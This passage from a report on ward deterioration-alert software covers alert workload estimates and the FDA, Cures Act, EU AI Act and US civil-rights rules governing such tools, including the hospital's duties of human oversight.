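All of this depends on staff being able to manage the number of alerts. A full ward of 24 patients who each stay five days admits an average of 4.8 patients a day. In eCART's live test, each admission produced about 104 scores, which would mean about 500 scores a day on this ward. An alert threshold of 97 flags 3.1% of scores, so staff would get about 16 alerts a day, of which about two would be correct.

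Most of those alerts are repeats. At Yale, 12.9% of patients reached the same threshold at some point in their stay. On this ward, that would mean 0.6 newly flagged patients a day. The workload therefore depends heavily on how staff handle repeat alerts for patients they have already assessed.

| Review policy | Alerts a day | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 93, ten minutes for every alert | 36 | 6 hours 4 minutes |
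| Threshold 97, ten minutes for every alert | 16 | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| Threshold 97, 20 minutes for a patient's first alert and 3 for each repeat | 16 | 58 minutes |

The review times are assumptions, and the figures leave out any treatment or team visit that follows. The figures also combine two groups of hospitals, so those for a real ward could be quite different.

The shorter policy doubles the time for a first assessment but takes less than half as long overall. Its weakness is the three-minute repeat check, which clinicians could start to click through without reviewing the patient. A new abnormal reading or a clear rise in the score should trigger another full assessment.

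In a hospital with 400 such beds, spending ten minutes on every alert at a threshold of 97 would take about 44 hours of staff time a day, more than one remote nursing post could provide even if staffed around the clock. The shorter policy would take about 16 hours a day, so one post with 24-hour cover could handle the average load. But alerts do not arrive evenly, so the hospital would need a second person for the busiest hours.

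The audit of misses is much smaller. At Yale's rates, about 80 patients a year would deteriorate on this ward, and about 19 of them would not reach the threshold beforehand. Someone could read all 19 records in full, at one or two a month.

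## What regulators require

American device law regulates the software's maker, who must test the model, publish its accuracy and label it as an aid to clinicians. Some deterioration models reach wards without going through this process, because the law exempts certain decision-support software and because suppliers, hospitals and the FDA disagree about what the exemption covers. The law leaves most decisions about staffing and response times to the hospital.

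### The rule behind eCART's clearance

The FDA cleared eCART as an "adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator". This category covers software that analyses vital signs to predict a patient's future condition, for staff to use alongside other information. The FDA created the category for a different product, Edwards Lifesciences' Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns of low blood pressure. Edwards asked the FDA to classify the product in 2016, and the agency agreed in 2018. *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022) added the category to federal regulations as 21 CFR 870.2210.

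Later products can enter the category by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. According to the summary that Innolitics reproduces, AgileMD compared eCART with CLEWICU, which predicts respiratory failure and unstable circulation in intensive care. AgileMD also cited the Rothman Index software because that score was tested on ward patients.

The rule puts these devices in class II, the middle of three risk classes, and sets "special controls" that each maker must meet.

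| Subject | What the maker must provide | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Tests on an independent data set | Whether the data come from other hospitals |
| Patients | Clinical data representative of the intended patients, with any exclusions justified | How many patients each group needs |
| Accuracy | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, as percentages and as counts | Any minimum accuracy; calibration |
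| Data quality | Quality checks on sensor data, and consistent output across the expected range of data quality | How old a reading may be |
| Failures | Measures against user error and faulty components | Whether the software must ever withhold a score |
| Usability | An assessment of the risk that users misread the output | Whether users notice a wrong score |
| Label | Expected performance in all intended populations and settings, key assumptions, and the time before the predicted event | How large a gap between groups is acceptable |

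eCART's tests at 21 outside hospitals therefore went further than the rule's wording requires. A company could arguably satisfy the same wording with new patients from the hospital that supplied its training data.

The FDA identified the risk that overreliance on the indicator could lead to delayed or incorrect treatment. It addresses this risk with usability testing and labelling. A usability test can show that nurses understand that a score of 93 does not mean a 93% risk, but nurses who pass the test could still follow a wrong alert on a busy night.

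### How eCART's label relies on clinicians

eCART's label limits its use to trained medical professionals and to ward patients aged 18 or over. It says that predictions are "for reference only" and that staff should not base treatment on the score alone. The software also lets users acknowledge a prediction and record their next steps, which the summary describes as "based on their independent medical judgment". AgileMD and the FDA thus treat a clinician's decision as part of normal use.

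A hospital could follow this label and send every score of 97 directly to a rapid response team, because the team would assess each patient before giving treatment. A standing order to give fluid to every patient who reached 97 would conflict with the label.

In cases between these two, much depends on the hospital's own procedure. The same summary says the display "drives providers to follow standardized clinical workflows", which each hospital writes. If a workflow required transfer to intensive care at 97 unless a senior doctor objected, a junior nurse would have little of the independence assumed in the label.

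### The rule for sepsis software

The FDA has a separate category for software that predicts or diagnoses sepsis, 21 CFR 880.6316. It describes such software as an aid that must not be the sole factor in judging whether a patient has sepsis. The category allows alarms but excludes software meant to monitor how a patient responds to sepsis treatment. A hospital that treated a falling sepsis score as a reason to stop antibiotics would therefore be using the software outside its purpose.

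The category's detailed controls have been hard to find. Innolitics' *Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis*, a copy of an FDA database entry last updated in November 2025, listed the category under another number, 880.6313, and reported that no published regulation was found for that number. The clearances give a better idea of how the FDA applies the category.

Bayesian Health's application included both tests with missing data and a plan to monitor the device after launch, investigate any loss of accuracy, correct it if necessary and tell users how the device is performing. eCART's summary describes neither. The Bayesian Health device's screen lists clinical factors that may have contributed to each flag, so a reviewer can check them.

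### Input age, abstention and results by group

The cardiovascular rule does not limit how old a model's inputs can be. Its data-quality controls concern sensors, which suits software that reads a monitor continuously. On a ward, a blood pressure reading may have been accurate when taken but be eight hours old when the model uses it. The rule does not mention tests with old readings, but the FDA could ask for them because the rule requires consistent output across the expected range of data quality.

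The rule also does not require a model to withhold scores when inputs are faulty or missing. A maker could choose that safeguard, or it could fill in the missing values and describe how it did so.

The rule requires disclosure for patient groups but sets no minimum performance level, so the racial-group thresholds that AgileMD says eCART met must have come from elsewhere. The company's summary also calls eCART's performance across four illnesses "comparable", although sensitivity was much higher for COVID-19 than for the other three. Without a defined limit on such differences, nobody can say that this description is wrong.

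The public description of the sepsis category also contains no limit on how old input data can be, no rule for when a device should withhold a prediction, and no standard for performance in patient subgroups. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's device even though the device missed its own 80% target, so meeting the target was not strictly required for clearance.

### The Cures Act exemption

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To be excluded, software must pass all four tests below. The middle column gives FDA's interpretation of each test, from *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The last column is an inference about how that interpretation applies to a typical ward model.

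| Test in the Act | How the FDA reads it | A typical deterioration model |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns | Vital signs taken at separate visits are generally not a pattern, but hourly readings can be | Depends on how often staff or monitors take readings |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Covers laboratory results and blood pressures in the record | Passes if it passes the first test |
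| Supports a professional's decision with recommendations | Excludes a specific diagnostic output or directive | Probably fails, because it flags one patient as being in danger |
| Lets the professional independently review the basis of the recommendation | Excludes critical, time-sensitive decisions | Fails |

The fourth test is that the software must not be intended for clinicians to rely on "primarily". For software that supports non-urgent decisions, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the training data and the validation results. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

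That last recommendation is closer to a rule on missing data than anything in the cardiovascular controls. In one of the FDA's examples, software that tracks how far patients with lung disease walk shows the date of each measurement and warns when days are missing. Oddly, the FDA describes this for software that isn't regulated as a device, but the rule for cleared ward software doesn't mention it.

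### What the January 2026 guidance changed

On 6 January 2026, the FDA issued a new version of its guidance on the exemption. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the FDA had not asked for public comment on changes of this size.

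Lawyers disagreed about how much the FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software had changed the rules. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) described no fundamental deregulation, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental. But Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* described a rewrite that significantly relaxed the rules.

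For ward alerts, the dispute concerned the 2022 guidance's discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions under the third test. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reported that the FDA had removed this discussion. The article concluded that clinicians could now use software in more ways without it being classed as a device. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* concluded instead that software for time-critical decisions remains a device. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* explained that the FDA had moved the issue to the fourth test, where urgency still counts against an exemption.

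The text supports AGG on the outcome. Under the fourth test, the FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to qualify, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that urgency makes automation bias worse. Software must pass all four tests to be exempt, so an urgent alert that fails the fourth is not exempt even if it passes the third.

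JD Supra correctly reported that the FDA had removed the discussion from the third test. One reference remained there, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January without that reference, noting that this aligned the text with the 6 January update. It kept the passages under the fourth test.

Under the January guidance, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device requirements for software that offers only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests. This change does little for ward models. In the guidance's examples, software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts can benefit, but the same software remains a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

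Another example in the guidance, even closer to a ward score, is software that analyses hourly oxygen and pulse readings, which may come from the health record, to find signs of deterioration and alert a professional. The FDA calls this a device and says it fails all four tests. A model that uses vital signs taken every six hours might avoid the objection about patterns, but its alerts would still be urgent.

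The guidance is not binding, so a supplier could argue in court that the Act exempts its model. The guidance was still the FDA's position in September 2026. That month, Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* discussed a separate FDA paper, which sets no new requirements.

### The Epic index and scores that hospitals build

By the reasoning in this guidance, the Epic Deterioration Index is a device because it analyses patient data to predict an emergency and hospitals use it to send urgent alerts. Whether the FDA has cleared it is a separate question. MedTech Dive reported in 2022 that Epic's sepsis model had no clearance, but that doesn't establish the index's status. A hospital should ask Epic for the index's clearance number or, if it has none, for the company's written reasons for thinking it doesn't need one.

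The FDA's guidance contains no exception for scores that hospitals build themselves. Its four tests concern what software does and who uses it. Hospitals have nevertheless used such models for years before any clearance, as Johns Hopkins did with TREWS.

RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal from Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA. He wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, so that the models are regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

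### Should a ward score count as a device?

Supporters of device regulation can point out that a nurse cannot recalculate hundreds of decision trees before answering an alert. Clearance also makes accuracy figures public, including how often eCART misses deteriorating patients in five racial groups. By contrast, hospitals learned of the original Epic sepsis model's weaknesses mainly from outside researchers.

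Some suppliers distinguished between diagnosing an illness and predicting one. Christina Silcox, a health policy researcher, told MedTech Dive that people had been unsure about this distinction, and that the FDA had in effect answered that a risk score is "still a device". The distinction matters little for a ward patient, because a wrong prediction can delay treatment as easily as a wrong diagnosis.

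Opponents argue that the FDA has narrowed an exemption that Congress meant to be broad. According to Medmarc, Senator Bill Cassidy complained in 2024 that the earlier guidance departed from the terms of the Cures Act. The Act's fourth test is whether the software is intended to let a clinician review the basis of a recommendation, and its wording does not mention urgency.

That objection has some merit. A nurse can check a NEWS2 total in under a minute, yet under the FDA's interpretation, even a simple program that calculated the total and sent an emergency alert at 7 points might be a device, because it would be supporting an urgent decision. Requiring clearance could also discourage hospitals from building models for their own patients, or from adjusting them when those patients change.

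The case for regulation is stronger for a model sold to hundreds of hospitals than for one a hospital builds itself, because one hidden fault can harm patients in all of them and buyers cannot easily inspect the model. A hospital that builds its own model has the training data and can question the developers. It still needs independent testing, since the developers have an interest in finding that the model works. Gottlieb's middle course could require this testing without a full device application.

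Clearance establishes that a model is equivalent to an existing device. No rule described here requires a company to show that its alerts reduce deaths, so clearance would not settle whether a hospital should use the model.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives hospitals duties of their own when they use high-risk AI. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's assessment before sale. A deterioration model would often fall into this group.

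Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or disregard it, and stop the system. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A screen that showed a score with no way to check or dismiss it would probably not meet these requirements.

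Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers, here hospitals, to follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hospitals that control the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Hospitals must also monitor the system and, if it may pose a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

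The requirement for authority and support matters most on a ward. A hospital would struggle to meet it if the night nurse it named as overseer had no time to review alerts or could not dismiss one without a doctor's permission. But the article does not specify a staffing ratio, a response time or a numerical limit on the age of input data.

A 2026 amendment changed the timetable for medical devices. Hospitals should take the starting date from the amended Act, because guides written before the amendment give the old date.

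### American rules on discrimination and transparency

A US civil rights rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies to hospitals that receive federal health funding. As issued in 2024, it forbids them to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of "patient care decision support tools". The term includes tools that are not automated, such as paper charts.

Since May 2025, the rule has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. An American hospital would have to make these efforts for a model that uses age and sex, as the Danish one does.

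A search based on inputs can overlook a model that never receives a patient's race but still misses more deteriorations in one racial group, because of biased oximeters or unequal testing. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but the hospital would discover the difference in missed deteriorations only by comparing the model's results between groups. The rule does not say how large a difference is acceptable.

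From January 2025, a separate federal rule required developers of certified health record software to let users see information about the purpose, training data, validation and fairness testing of each predictive tool they supply. The rule applies whether or not the FDA considers the tool a device, so it could help a hospital that uses the Epic index. It does not require developers to publish the information, so outside researchers may still be unable to see it.

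In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so a hospital should check whether they still apply before relying on them. It can also require the same disclosures in its purchase contract, so that the vendor would still have to provide them if the requirements were removed.

### Who is responsible for what

| Requirement | Who bears it | What is left to the hospital |
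|---|---|---|
| Validation, accuracy figures and usability testing under 21 CFR 870.2210 | Manufacturer | Testing on local patients, choosing a threshold and setting input age limits |
| A label that makes the score an aid to judgement | Manufacturer | Naming reviewers, giving them time and writing a workflow that lets them disagree |
| Adjunctive use of sepsis software under 21 CFR 880.6316 | Manufacturer, through the device's design and label | Making sure that no protocol treats a flag as a diagnosis |
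| The Cures Act's four tests | Developer claiming the exemption | Asking for the clearance number or the reasons for having none |
| Status of a score built in-house | The hospital, as developer; how far the FDA will enforce its rules is unsettled | Legal advice, independent testing and monitoring |
| Design for human oversight, EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | Checking that staff can override and stop the system in practice |
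| Competent oversight, monitoring and logs, EU AI Act, Article 26 | The hospital, as deployer | Deciding how many reviewers it needs and how fast they must respond |
| Non-discrimination, 45 CFR 92.210 | The hospital | Measuring misses by patient group and deciding what gap requires action |
| Disclosure about predictive tools in certified record software, proposed for removal | Software developer | Reading the disclosures, or securing them by contract |
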